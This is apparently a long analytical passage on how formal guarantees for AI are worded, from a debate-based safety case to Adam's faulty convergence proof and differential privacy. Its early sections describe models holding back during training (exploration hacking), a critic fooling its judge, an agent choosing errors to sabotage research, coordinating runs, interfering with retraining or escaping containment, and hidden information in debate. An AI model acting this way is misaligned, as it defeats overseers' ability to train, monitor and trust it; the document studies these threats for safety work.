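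They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which gives verdicts but can't be inspected. If every step has a sensitivity of at least 4 and there are five levels, being right 95 percent of the time takes at least about 920 human verdicts. If every step needs all 99 of its subclaims, the number rises to billions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open whether stability was necessary, and this result shows that it essentially is for protocols of this kind.

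That makes the blank evidence box on stability more serious. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires most questions in AI research to have stable arguments, and they wrote that they were not yet sure how to support this. Some questions probably do, such as whether a technique has worked in most published tests. But the result of a single experiment often depends on clean data, correct code and a fair comparison, and an argument becomes less stable with each condition that must hold. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest building stable arguments from many independent pieces of evidence, but someone must then judge whether the pieces are independent.

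### Whether the judges find the truth

Even a perfect protocol would only reproduce the result of an exhaustive debate, in which judges consider every branch. Buhl and colleagues assume that such a debate would mostly reach the truth, but they list reasons why it might not. Some truths may be known only through experience and be hard to defend step by step. A debater might also use the same word in different senses in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one of the subclaims would miss the change.

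Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but a shared bias would not, and the debaters would learn to exploit it. Learned rewards have a similar problem, because a system with zero regret may be giving people wrong answers that they prefer. Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates on questions with known answers, but admit that good results in mathematics may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

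Experimental results so far are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that short debates failed to make judges more accurate in early studies. But debate beat advice from a single model when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The finding in the paper's title matters because Buhl and colleagues would have a model stand in for the human judge during training. If weaker models don't benefit from debate as people do, the model may reward the wrong debater when a person would not.

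### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Theorems about the game describe how the best players would play, but they don't show that training produces such players. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do use a learning guarantee, but for a different purpose. To prove that a good Bob exists, they imagine one who learns by gradient descent. Whenever Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth by a margin of δ or more, he takes a step to correct them. A regret bound limits the number of steps to about

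9 · 2^q / δ²

where q is the number of subclaims at each level. After that, Alice can no longer find a difference of that size. Each step compares Bob's figures with the true answers, which nobody has, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the algorithm "cannot be run". The regret bound therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists and limits his size, but a developer would have to find him by other means.

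The equilibrium theorem also indicates how close to equilibrium training must come. Suppose each claim depends on a majority of three subclaims, which gives a sensitivity of 2, and the debate has five levels. Guaranteeing at most 0.1 percent wrong answers then requires each debater's average payoff to be within about 0.000003 of the best it could get, on a scale where the last round is worth at most 1. The model must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly on all but one question in 320,000, and its arguments must be stable equally often.

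For a 1,000-bit question, Bob might need as many as 4 × 10¹⁸ calls to Alice's network, leaving aside constant factors. An exhaustive debate of this size would leave people only 243 claims to judge. The bound is more useful for showing that the number of calls Bob needs doesn't grow explosively as questions get longer. A trained network might manage with far fewer calls, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would.

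Buhl and colleagues divide the evidence on training into three parts. First, a proof should show that efficient players at equilibrium exist. Second, shrinking gains should show that training has converged. Third, the developer must show that it has converged to the right place, and they offer little evidence for this part. They cite computers' ability to quickly solve games small enough to write out as a table, but add that debate is not such a game. They call it "mostly a hunch" that the main remaining danger is exploration hacking, and leave that evidence box blank.

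Exploration hacking occurs when a model avoids highly rewarded behaviour during training so that the behaviour is not reinforced. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only behaviour that the model tries. If Bob knows a decisive reply to one of Alice's arguments in a debate but never uses it, training never rewards that reply. The training curve levels off as it would at a true equilibrium, so shrinking gains do not show whether training has reached one.

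In 2025, the idea that a model could resist training by holding back was a hypothesis. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to hold back on chosen tasks, then tried to restore their performance with reinforcement learning. Some of the models resisted while still learning normally on other tasks. Leading models did not hold back by default, but when they had enough information about their training, several reasoned about doing so and some did. Simple monitors detected the behaviour, and training on examples of good answers quickly reversed it. But Jang and colleagues had built the behaviour in deliberately, and their models reasoned about it openly, so a more capable model with its own reasons to hold back might be much harder to catch.

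The sketch calls for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her winnings hardly fall, Buhl and colleagues would take that as evidence that Alice was not holding back. But exploration hacking can undermine this further training too. Bob may avoid his own best replies, which would leave Alice's winnings high. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of robust guarantees "a major gap" and expect closing it to require new methods for looking inside models.

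A commenter on UK AISI's forum version of the sketch argued that a complete solution would be nearly as hard as alignment. Suppose a model knows a long password that people could check but not guess. Random attempts would practically never produce it, so rewarding the right password has no effect unless the model reveals it. A method that always extracted such secrets would make the model tell people everything they could verify. This is a strong objection to a guarantee that covers every case, but a developer may have an easier task if the guarantee only has to cover a moderately capable model and a narrow set of questions. The commenter agreed that some cases looked very doable.

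Experiments with debate training are somewhat encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback, reports that debate kept the judge's performance up as training pressure grew. It also raised the model's peak accuracy and prevented the later decline. However, the paper also describes an earlier experiment on mathematical reasoning in which the model that proposed answers became more accurate while its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Both results concern average performance under particular training set-ups, not how far the models were from equilibrium.

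### Keeping the error rate down in use

A model that has learned to debate honestly may receive new kinds of questions in deployment, or behave differently when its inputs suggest that training is over. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to continue training during deployment, with debaters examining every answer and action and the developer retraining the model after every k answers or actions. This is a reasonable precaution, but its formal guarantee rests on Christiano's low-stakes bound, which is proved only for convex losses.

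In a footnote, they give a version of that bound for a model that already makes some errors. The total loss over T actions is on the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is the most that one action can cost. With ε′ at 0.1 percent and 100,000 actions, the second term is 100ρ, the cost of 100 of the worst errors. If the constants are 1, the first term is 316ρ even when retraining follows every single action, and less frequent retraining makes it larger. The formula therefore can't show that errors stay close to ε′ during a single run of this length. The protocol from Li and colleagues may help more, because its guarantee applies to each question separately and doesn't assume that questions in use resemble those in training.

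Another footnote seems to be missing a "not", which could mislead anyone who quotes it. Both the paper and the forum version read, "Our argument does guarantee robustness to distribution shifts". The intended wording seems to be "does not guarantee", since according to the end of the same footnote, stronger exploration guarantees might make robustness guarantees possible.

### A hundred errors

If ε is 0.1 percent and the agent takes 100,000 actions in one run, it makes up to 100 errors on average. If these errors were random, most would be harmless, such as a mislabelled chart or a wasted hour of computing. Suppose that sabotage requires errors in five particular actions, including changes to a dataset, the script that checks it and the log that records the change. If errors are independent, the chance that all five actions go wrong is 10⁻¹⁵. But a model that chooses its errors could make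 all five deliberately and still average no more than 100 errors per run.

In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as possible, which the institute's research agenda calls the worst case for safety. They then argue that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and that the agent can't take that many in one run. For example, 100 errors would be tolerable if Z were 1,000 but not if it were 50. Nobody has measured Z. Buhl and colleagues would estimate it by having experts think through possible attacks, and they note that it may fall as continued training makes the model more capable.

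An average of 100 errors per run also allows some runs to have far more. An agent could behave perfectly in 999 runs and take only bad actions in the next, and its error rate would still be 0.1 percent. The calculation therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run as well as an average across runs.

The developer would also hold n debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passes them all. If a false paper has a 10 percent chance of passing each debate and the debates are independent, its chance of passing five is 1 in 100,000. But a paper that exploits a bias shared by all the judges may pass every time. Buhl and colleagues recognise this and say that a saboteur would need a paper that fools the judges "very robustly".

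A model may also do harm without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies an earlier debate protocol in which one side reports a probability at each step and the other may challenge it. The reports only have to be accurate within a tolerance, so a debater can push each one slightly in a chosen direction and still win. These pushes can carry information unrelated to the debate, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for deviations that persist over many steps, which limits this method but not every other method. An AI researcher might similarly write a paper that steers the company away from a promising safety technique, and if all its statements were true, it would not add to the count of errors.

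In the forum discussion, one author agreed that the claim about the setting is the weakest part of the sketch, and wrote that they had not stressed enough that "the deployment set-up just won't be upheld", for instance because the agent persuades someone to relax the rules or interferes with its own retraining.

The claim also assumes that the agent has no outside connection and that separate runs can't coordinate. If 50 runs could coordinate, they would have 5,000 errors to use instead of 100.

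The premise that the agent is contained needs engineering evidence, such as regular inspections and attempts by outsiders to break the isolation, because no theorem about debate limits the chance that somebody leaves a connection open. Buhl and colleagues suggest external verification, but they work out the argument only for sabotage through research papers and leave escape and malicious code to similar arguments. An agent that escapes also acts without debate or retraining, so the limit ε no longer applies to its actions.

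## How the wording changes from theorem to announcement and policy

Buhl and colleagues left blank boxes in their debate safety case to show where they had no evidence. Most people instead learn about a theorem from an abstract, a press release or a news story, which have less room to state its conditions. Journalists drop some conditions, but in several cases the researchers or their universities had dropped them first.

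### A guarantee against unwanted behaviour

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a 2019 article in the journal Science, let the user of a learning algorithm define what it must avoid. The user supplies a measure g, which is above zero when a trained model behaves badly, and a tolerance δ. The algorithm a, trained on data D, must then satisfy

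Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

They call an algorithm that does this Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels who reasons about the future in probabilities.

As in PAC learning, such a guarantee can involve two percentages. Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that misses at most 0.1 percent of malignant tumours, and sets δ at 5 percent. If the hospital could collect new training data many times and train a classifier each time, at most 5 percent of the classifiers would miss more than 0.1 percent of malignant tumours. The guarantee does not limit how many tumours those classifiers miss. It also relies on the i.i.d. assumption.

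A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a candidate model and the other to test whether the candidate meets the constraint with enough confidence. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". An algorithm that always gave this answer would satisfy every constraint, so readers of the guarantee also need to know how often the algorithm finds a usable model.

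The strictest version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one for any data within a known range, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades on a four-point scale and wants the average error for men and women to differ by at most 0.05. It reserves 10,000 students of each sex for the test. Individual errors lie between −4 and 4, so at 95 percent confidence Hoeffding's inequality leaves an uncertainty of about 0.24 in the difference. No model could pass, because the uncertainty is larger than the allowed difference. Student's t-test, which treats the averages as normally distributed, leaves an uncertainty of only about 0.02 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8.

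Thomas and colleagues therefore often used the t-test. They call the resulting algorithms "quasi-Seldonian", meaning that the algorithms rely on "reasonable but false assumptions". On data from 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods favoured men by about 0.3 grade points, while the quasi-Seldonian ones kept the difference within 0.05. In a second experiment, a quasi-Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. In 200 trials it never chose settings that made low blood sugar more prevalent, whereas a standard algorithm penalised for low blood sugar often did. By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure mean, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate in the simulator is below about 1.5 percent.

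Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in the article that the framework doesn't give machines human values or prevent bad behaviour that the user never thought of. They also write that nobody should use the insulin settings on patients as they stand.

The article in Science dropped some of the caution in its preprint. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) said that "it is impossible to guarantee that undesirable behavior will never occur". The corresponding paragraph in Science omits that sentence, although the formula still contains δ. The main article also calls the insulin algorithm Seldonian, while the supplement calls it quasi-Seldonian. A reader of the main article would probably think the strict guarantee applied to the insulin experiment.

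Two universities then announced the work. UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees* mentions "probabilistic constraints" but describes the insulin experiment as improving a pump's controller while "guaranteeing that it would not increase the frequency of hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar). That description omits the probability, the simulator and the approximate test. Stanford News (2019) keeps "high-probability", mentions the simulator, and says the group "isn't ready to test this algorithm on real people". It also reports that policy makers were insisting on assurances about automated systems, which may help explain why a university would put "guarantees" in a headline.

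News coverage varied as much as the releases. *Even computer algorithms can be biased* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) quoted Thomas as saying that the algorithm would avoid the specified behaviour "with high probability", and described the diabetes data as simulated. The newspaper also consulted an outsider, the MIT doctor and researcher Leo Anthony Celi. He objected that machine learning experts have to stay involved after the design stage to see whether an algorithm is behaving badly. Such monitoring is a practical response to the assumption about data, since somebody has to notice when the patient population changes.

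The Next Web's *They promised us the robots wouldn’t attack…* opened by reporting that researchers claimed to have a framework that "guarantees AI won't misbehave". Techzine's *Scientists develop new framework that keeps AI in check* said the algorithms could extend Asimov's laws of robotics, "with the guarantee that the robots do not exhibit undesirable behavior". But Thomas chose the name "Seldonian" for the algorithms because, in his reading of the novels, Asimov's laws fail by demanding certainty. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the researchers' explanation for the public, explains that the guarantees "hold with high-probability, not certainty", because a machine that needed certainty could never act.

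Later papers by researchers in the field vary in how carefully they word the guarantees. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas, Thomas and colleagues, offers software engineers "provably safe and fair machine learning algorithms". The project's website, UMass Amherst's *Seldonian ML*, mentions machine-checked proofs of the guarantees. Such proofs can rule out a mistake in the derivation, but they can't show that next year's applicants will resemble last year's. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which extends the approach to the long-term effects of decisions, states that its guarantees hold only if "the world has not changed" since the data was collected. It adds that this assumption is especially doubtful in its setting, because measuring long-term effects takes years. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also restates the earlier guarantee accurately, as a conditional,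 high-probability bound.

### A lower bound reported as inevitability

A theorem can also make AI look worse than the mathematics shows. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often certain language models hallucinate, or give plausible but false answers. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and many readers took the result as the company's admission that hallucinations will never stop.

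The theorem is about base models, which have learned to reproduce the distribution of their training text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. The proof turns such a model into a classifier. Let E be the number of possible false statements and V the number of valid ones. The classifier marks a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. In the test, half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. The base model's rate of false statements is then at least

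2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − c

where c measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The classifier can make two kinds of error, and both lead to false statements. If it marks a false statement as valid, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E and will sometimes produce it. If it marks a valid statement as false, the model has given that statement too little probability. A calibrated model still assigns the right total probability to statements below the threshold, and because few statements are valid, most of that total goes to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test contributes only half of the classifier's error rate. With a classifier error of 10 percent, a V/E of 0.5 percent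 and a c of 1 percent, the model produces false statements at least 18.5 percent of the time.

A Live Science article republished from The Conversation attributes the factor of 2 to mistakes that accumulate as a model predicts one word after another. But Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis does not depend on next-word prediction and would apply to any method of fitting the distribution.

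A second theorem concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data can predict. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With N training examples, and E now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the rate of false answers is, with 99 percent probability, at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c

In the introduction, Kalai and colleagues summarise this by writing that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, one would expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of them. That figure holds in the limit of a very large number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum of 18 percent for 100 million examples and 7.7 percent for a million. For 100,000 examples the minimum is below zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. The difference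 hardly matters for a model trained on much of the internet, but it would matter to a company that applied the 20 percent figure to its own small archive.

The theorem allows a model to avoid hallucinating if it is not calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it would be a very poor model of ordinary text. In the heading of that passage, they write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". The title of an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, already included the calibration condition.

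OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate*, published with the paper on 5 September 2025, lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions and answers, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain."

Thirteen days later, Computerworld published an article headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". As quoted by FlowingData, the article listed three factors that made hallucinations inevitable: facts that appear rarely in the training data, models that cannot represent a task, and problems that are too hard for any computer. The paper uses all three to explain errors, but its example of the third is a request to decrypt a message, and it counts "I don't know" as a valid answer to that request.

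The claim then spread to people who had to give advice. Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) cited Computerworld and reported that OpenAI had said there was "no way" AI would ever stop hallucinating. In *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*, guidance from a university library, McKissock (2025) wrote, "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable", citing the paper and Computerworld but not OpenAI's post. The advice to check facts when using generative AI is sound, and current error rates would have justified it without any theorem.

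OpenAI's own wording made the misreading easier. In the same post, OpenAI writes that accuracy "will never reach 100%", because some questions have no answer anyone could determine, and that for arbitrary facts "some errors are inevitable" even with labelled data. A hurried reader could easily mistake either statement for a claim about hallucinations. But accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, so a model that declines to answer lowers its accuracy without hallucinating.

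OpenAI illustrates the difference with test results. On a set of factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. When it did answer, it was right about 46 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the older model. OpenAI's evidence for this improvement is an ordinary test, not the theorem.

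The post's statement "They are not" is true because a model that can always decline to answer exists, but a model that declined every question would also satisfy it. The theorem doesn't show that developers can train a chatbot that is both broadly useful and free of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. OpenAI acknowledges in the post that its models still hallucinate.

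Live Science called hallucinations "mathematically inevitable" too, but most of its article is about whether OpenAI's remedy would work. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75 percent confident, and deducting enough points for wrong answers that a less confident guess would lower its expected score. For a 75 percent threshold, the paper's formula gives a deduction of three points, as Live Science reports, although the paper's text says two. The article's objection is that people might abandon a chatbot that declined 30 percent of their questions. This commercial objection is a serious argument that hallucinations will persist, but not that they are mathematically inevitable.

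Later descriptions by the researchers emphasized incentives more. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) presented a scoring rule meant to eliminate hallucinations, although the talk's published summary also includes the claim that pre-trained models "must hallucinate" on content they cannot classify. The work appeared in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a title that would be much harder to report as a proof that hallucination is inevitable.

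### "Provably beneficial" machines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the phrase "provably beneficial" for AI that pursues human preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. The best-known theorem behind the idea comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and others. The theorem concerns a robot's incentives rather than its error rate, so it isn't a learning guarantee in the usual sense, although the robot does learn from the human's choices.

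In the game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot gives the action a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's value and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. Under these assumptions, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

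Both assumptions matter. If the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten, waiting is worth 5, which is still better than acting. But if the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting only 8.5, so it goes ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse imperfect people and find this trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's mistakes. They conclude in their abstract that an appropriate level of uncertainty "leads to safer designs", which is a fair summary, although much depends on what counts as "appropriate".

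"Provably beneficial" is a larger claim. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell treats it as a research goal and describes the kind of theorem he hopes for, without announcing one. He also warns that a proof is only as good as its assumptions about the real world. A reader who sees only the phrase could reasonably think the proof already exists.

The main published objection concerns realisability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples in which a programmer's mistake in the robot's model of possible human preferences removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. The robot may then be confident and wrong, like the learner that settled on the wrong rate of drug reactions. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified part of the program is correct.

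Defenders of Russell's approach can reply, much as Bengio and colleagues do for Scientist AI, that the robot should start with a very broad range of possibilities. But that breadth doesn't help much with an error in how the robot interprets what people do.

### Five kinds of change

The changes in wording fall into five types, and one sentence can contain several of them. The table gives an example of each.

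| Type of change | Wording | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| A condition dropped | "guarantees AI won't misbehave" (The Next Web) | Models rarely violate a constraint the user wrote, if the data source stays the same |
| An average read as every case | "wouldn't send patients into a crash" (The Next Web) | Low blood sugar becomes no more prevalent on average than under the old settings |
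| A limit read as the present | "at least 20% of birthday queries wrong" (Live Science) | At least 7.7 percent for a million examples, and 20 percent only as N grows without end |
| A proxy read as harm | "provably safe and fair" (Hoag and colleagues) | The chosen measures stay within their limits |
| An ideal learner read as the trained one | "guaranteeing that it would not increase" (UMass Amherst) | An approximate test, used in a simulator |

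Dropped conditions are usually the easiest to restore, since a reader can find them in the theorem. It is harder to notice that a guarantee covers only an average, because the corrected sentence sounds so similar to the original. Suppose a patient's old insulin settings caused a dangerous drop in blood sugar on one day in 50, at random. New settings that caused an equally dangerous drop every time the patient went running, on one day in 60, would meet the constraint. The patient would be better off on average, but would be wrong to believe that running was safe.

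Limits and ideal learners often appear together. For example, LawZero's claims for Scientist AI depend on what a network would do with unlimited computation, and people are bound to read them as claims about a network that somebody can build. The difference is smaller in the insulin case. The t-test is a standard tool in medical research and its approximation may be very good with enough data, but "guaranteeing" was still the wrong word for it.

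A proxy is the hardest problem to correct from the theorem alone, because the theorem may be entirely accurate. *Innovation* (2026) gives an example from the framework behind the earlier work on hallucination. In that framework, a fact is any statement that the document distribution can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A true statement about a village that Wikipedia doesn't cover would count as a hallucination, but a false statement that an editor had added would not. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues separates valid statements from errors directly, but its theorems assume that the training data contain no errors.

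Researchers made several of these changes themselves, so careless journalism doesn't explain them. The sentence about 20 percent comes almost unchanged from the paper's introduction, and Live Science kept the restriction to base models. Researchers dropped "quasi" from the description of the insulin algorithm in their own article. The phrase "provably safe and fair" appears in an abstract written by people who know what the proofs assume. Lack of space is also a weak excuse, since the Los Angeles Times kept both the probability and the simulator in a short article for general readers.

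### How common the changes are

These cases can't show how often such changes happen. They attracted attention because the wording was striking, and a paper is much less likely to be noticed when announcements and policy documents repeat its conditions in full.

In the best-known systematic count in the area, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences. They found that 15 percent of the papers connected the work to a need in society and 1 percent discussed possible harms. Performance and generalisation were among the values the papers stated most often. This suggests that influential papers tend to leave it to later writers to explain what a result means for people outside the field. But Birhane and colleagues did not check whether abstracts and press releases matched the theorems.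 Li and colleagues counted guarantees and assumptions in papers on cyber-physical systems, but did not follow them into later texts.

Counting how often guarantees are overextended would require a random sample of papers with learning guarantees, including those that nobody wrote about. Readers who had not seen the later texts would list each theorem's conditions, and other readers would then check which conditions appear in the abstract, the announcement and the coverage. This second group would also have to judge whether each missing condition mattered. For instance, omitting the sample-size correction is harmless for a model trained on a very large corpus, but failing to mention the simulator could mislead a patient.

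## Corrections and whether later work took them up

OpenAI called the claim that hallucinations are inevitable a misconception, but within two weeks news stories were attributing that claim to OpenAI. Because publishing a correction doesn't ensure that others take it up, this section checks whether the claims made in later papers, products or rules changed. Practice doesn't have to change, since a developer can reasonably keep using a method after its proof fails, as long as nobody cites the proof.

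### The false proof behind Adam

Adam, the standard method for training neural networks, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and one of their squares. It moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced the method in *Adam* and presented a theorem that its regret after T rounds is at most on the order of √T for convex losses with bounded gradients and steps that shrink over time. They wrote that their analysis did not apply to non-convex problems, which include training neural networks.

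Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, a paper they first presented in 2018, disproved the theorem with a very simple kind of example. Suppose a learner picks a number x between −1 and 1. The loss is 3x in the first round and −x in each of the next two, and then the cycle repeats. A fixed x loses x in total over each cycle, so the best choice is −1. Ordinary gradient descent finds it, because the slopes push x three units down and then one unit up twice. (The step size scales all these units.)

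Adam can move x in the opposite direction. If its running average of squared slopes covers little more than one round, Adam divides the slope of 3 by about 2.9 and the two slopes of −1 by about 1.3 and 1.0. The first slope then moves x down by 1.05 units, and the other two move it up by 0.76 and 0.97, so over many cycles x drifts up to 1, the worst choice. The average regret settles at two thirds per round. Over a million rounds, the total is about 667,000, compared with a √T of 1,000.

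The proof had assumed that Adam's effective step size never grows. In the example, it grows every time the large slope's influence on the running average fades. Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest average so far instead of the current one. In the example, AMSGrad moves x down by 1.05 units and up by 0.35 twice, for a net move in the right direction.

The repair also had a faulty proof. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) noticed that one step replaced a changing factor with its upper limit in a sum where some terms could be negative. Increasing the factor on a negative term makes the sum smaller, so the upper bound doesn't follow. They found the same error in Kingma and Ba's proof and in three other papers. They posted their paper on 7 April 2019, and twelve days later Reddi and colleagues published a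 corrected proof, whose bound includes a constant factor missing from the original.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, that Adam converges if its memory of squared gradients is long enough for the problem. This is consistent with the counterexample, in which the losses are chosen after Adam's settings are fixed, whereas developers usually know their problem first and then tune the settings. The new theorem is weaker than the old one. It guarantees only that training approaches a point where the average gradient is zero, or the neighbourhood of such points if the data are noisy, and such a point need not be a good solution. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) bounds a form of regret, but one that discounts losses over time.

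For any settings fixed in advance, there is a problem on which Adam fails. Reddi and colleagues showed this for a range of settings that includes those used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extended the result to every fixed choice of the two memory lengths, with slopes no steeper than 3, and to popular variants such as AdamW and Muon. The effect can be small, however. With GPT-3's settings, Adam fails on the three-round example only if the first slope is between 2 and about 2.003, and the average regret is then below 0.002 per round. Rarer and larger gradients can do more harm.

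### How papers cited Adam before and after

Before the correction, other researchers built on the theorem. In *Neural Taylor Approximations*, Balduzzi, McWilliams and Butler-Yeoman (2016) wrote that Kingma and Ba "prove" the bound, restated it as their own Theorem 1, and named Adam as one of the methods their main result covered. Their main result still holds because it applies to any method with regret of order √T, including gradient descent. The correction removed Adam as an example, and would have left a theorem that relied on Adam alone without a valid proof.

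Specialists then changed their claims. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) describes Adam's convergence as having been an open problem even for simple quadratic losses. The correction also reached engineers. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a long review, reports the error in Adam's proof and refers readers to the later paper for details of the AMSGrad repair.

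The correction spread less widely outside research on optimisation. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, still states that Adam has regret of order √T. Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-K1*, describe a system that converts papers into a database for AI research agents. Their sample entry for the Adam paper lists the regret bound among its findings and the restriction to convex losses among its limitations, but does not mention the refutation. The system drew the entry from the paper's text, and Kingma and Ba's preprint, last revised in 2017, still contains the theorem.

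Products changed very little. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, includes AMSGrad as an option that is off by default, and Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad. ICLR, the conference that published Adam, gave Reddi and colleagues a best paper award in 2018. In 2025 it gave Kingma and Ba its Test of Time award, citing Adam's practical success without mentioning the theorem (ICLR, 2025).

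By the test above, the correction succeeded among people who prove theorems about Adam and partly failed elsewhere. The error did little damage because developers choose Adam for its results in practice. It would have mattered more in a safety case, because a regulator who had accepted the bound as evidence would have lost that evidence in 2018, even though the network had not changed.

### What a computer-checked proof would have caught

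Computer-checked proofs have become common in 2026, and checking would have caught both mistakes. A proof checker would have required a proof that Adam's effective step size never grows, and no such proof exists. It would also have rejected the substitution that Tran and Le found, unless someone had first proved that the terms were never negative.

A proof checker would accept a correct theorem about convex losses, even though no large neural network has a convex loss. It also cannot check whether a formal definition means what readers think it means. Researchers could prove a valid theorem using at least one of the two definitions of a debate argument's stability described earlier, but someone would still have to judge which definition fits arguments about AI research. The assumption about future data also goes unchecked, as with the Seldonian proofs. Computer checking removes one source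 of error but may make the others easier to overlook, because "verified" sounds like it describes the whole system.

### NIST's guidelines for privacy guarantees

Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

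Companies sell products based on this theorem, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was concerned about what they might promise. It gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody who uses its software could ever re-identify a person in the database. The theorem limits how much one person's data can affect a result, which is a much narrower claim.

NIST published a draft response in December 2023 and the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. The guidelines arrange the things a buyer should check in a pyramid. The top contains the value of ε and the unit of privacy, meaning whose data, or how much of it, the guarantee protects. The lower levels contain whatever can undermine the guarantee, down to how the organisation collects and secures the data. The guidelines also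 describe "privacy hazards", common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice.

A guarantee can be too weak if it covers too small a unit. If a messaging company promises ε = 1 for each message, a person who sent 50 messages has a guarantee of only ε = 50 for all of them together, which is too weak to mean anything. Repeated publication can also weaken a guarantee that looks very safe for a single release. If a statistic is released daily with ε = 0.1, simple addition brings the total to 36.5 by the end of a year. Software can also break the guarantee, for instance when rounding errors in the noise reveal the original number or when the time taken to answer a query depends on the data. Adding noise to the published statistics also doesn't protect people if an intruder can read the raw records.

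Most of these items have a counterpart for claims about error or regret.

| What a privacy claim should state | Counterpart for an error or regret claim |
|---|---|
| The value of ε | The limit and its confidence at the actual amount of data |
| The unit of privacy | Whether the limit covers one answer, one user or one whole run |
| The total over repeated releases | The total over the period of use, and how many versions the developer tested |
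| Correct software | Evidence that the theorem covers the system as built |
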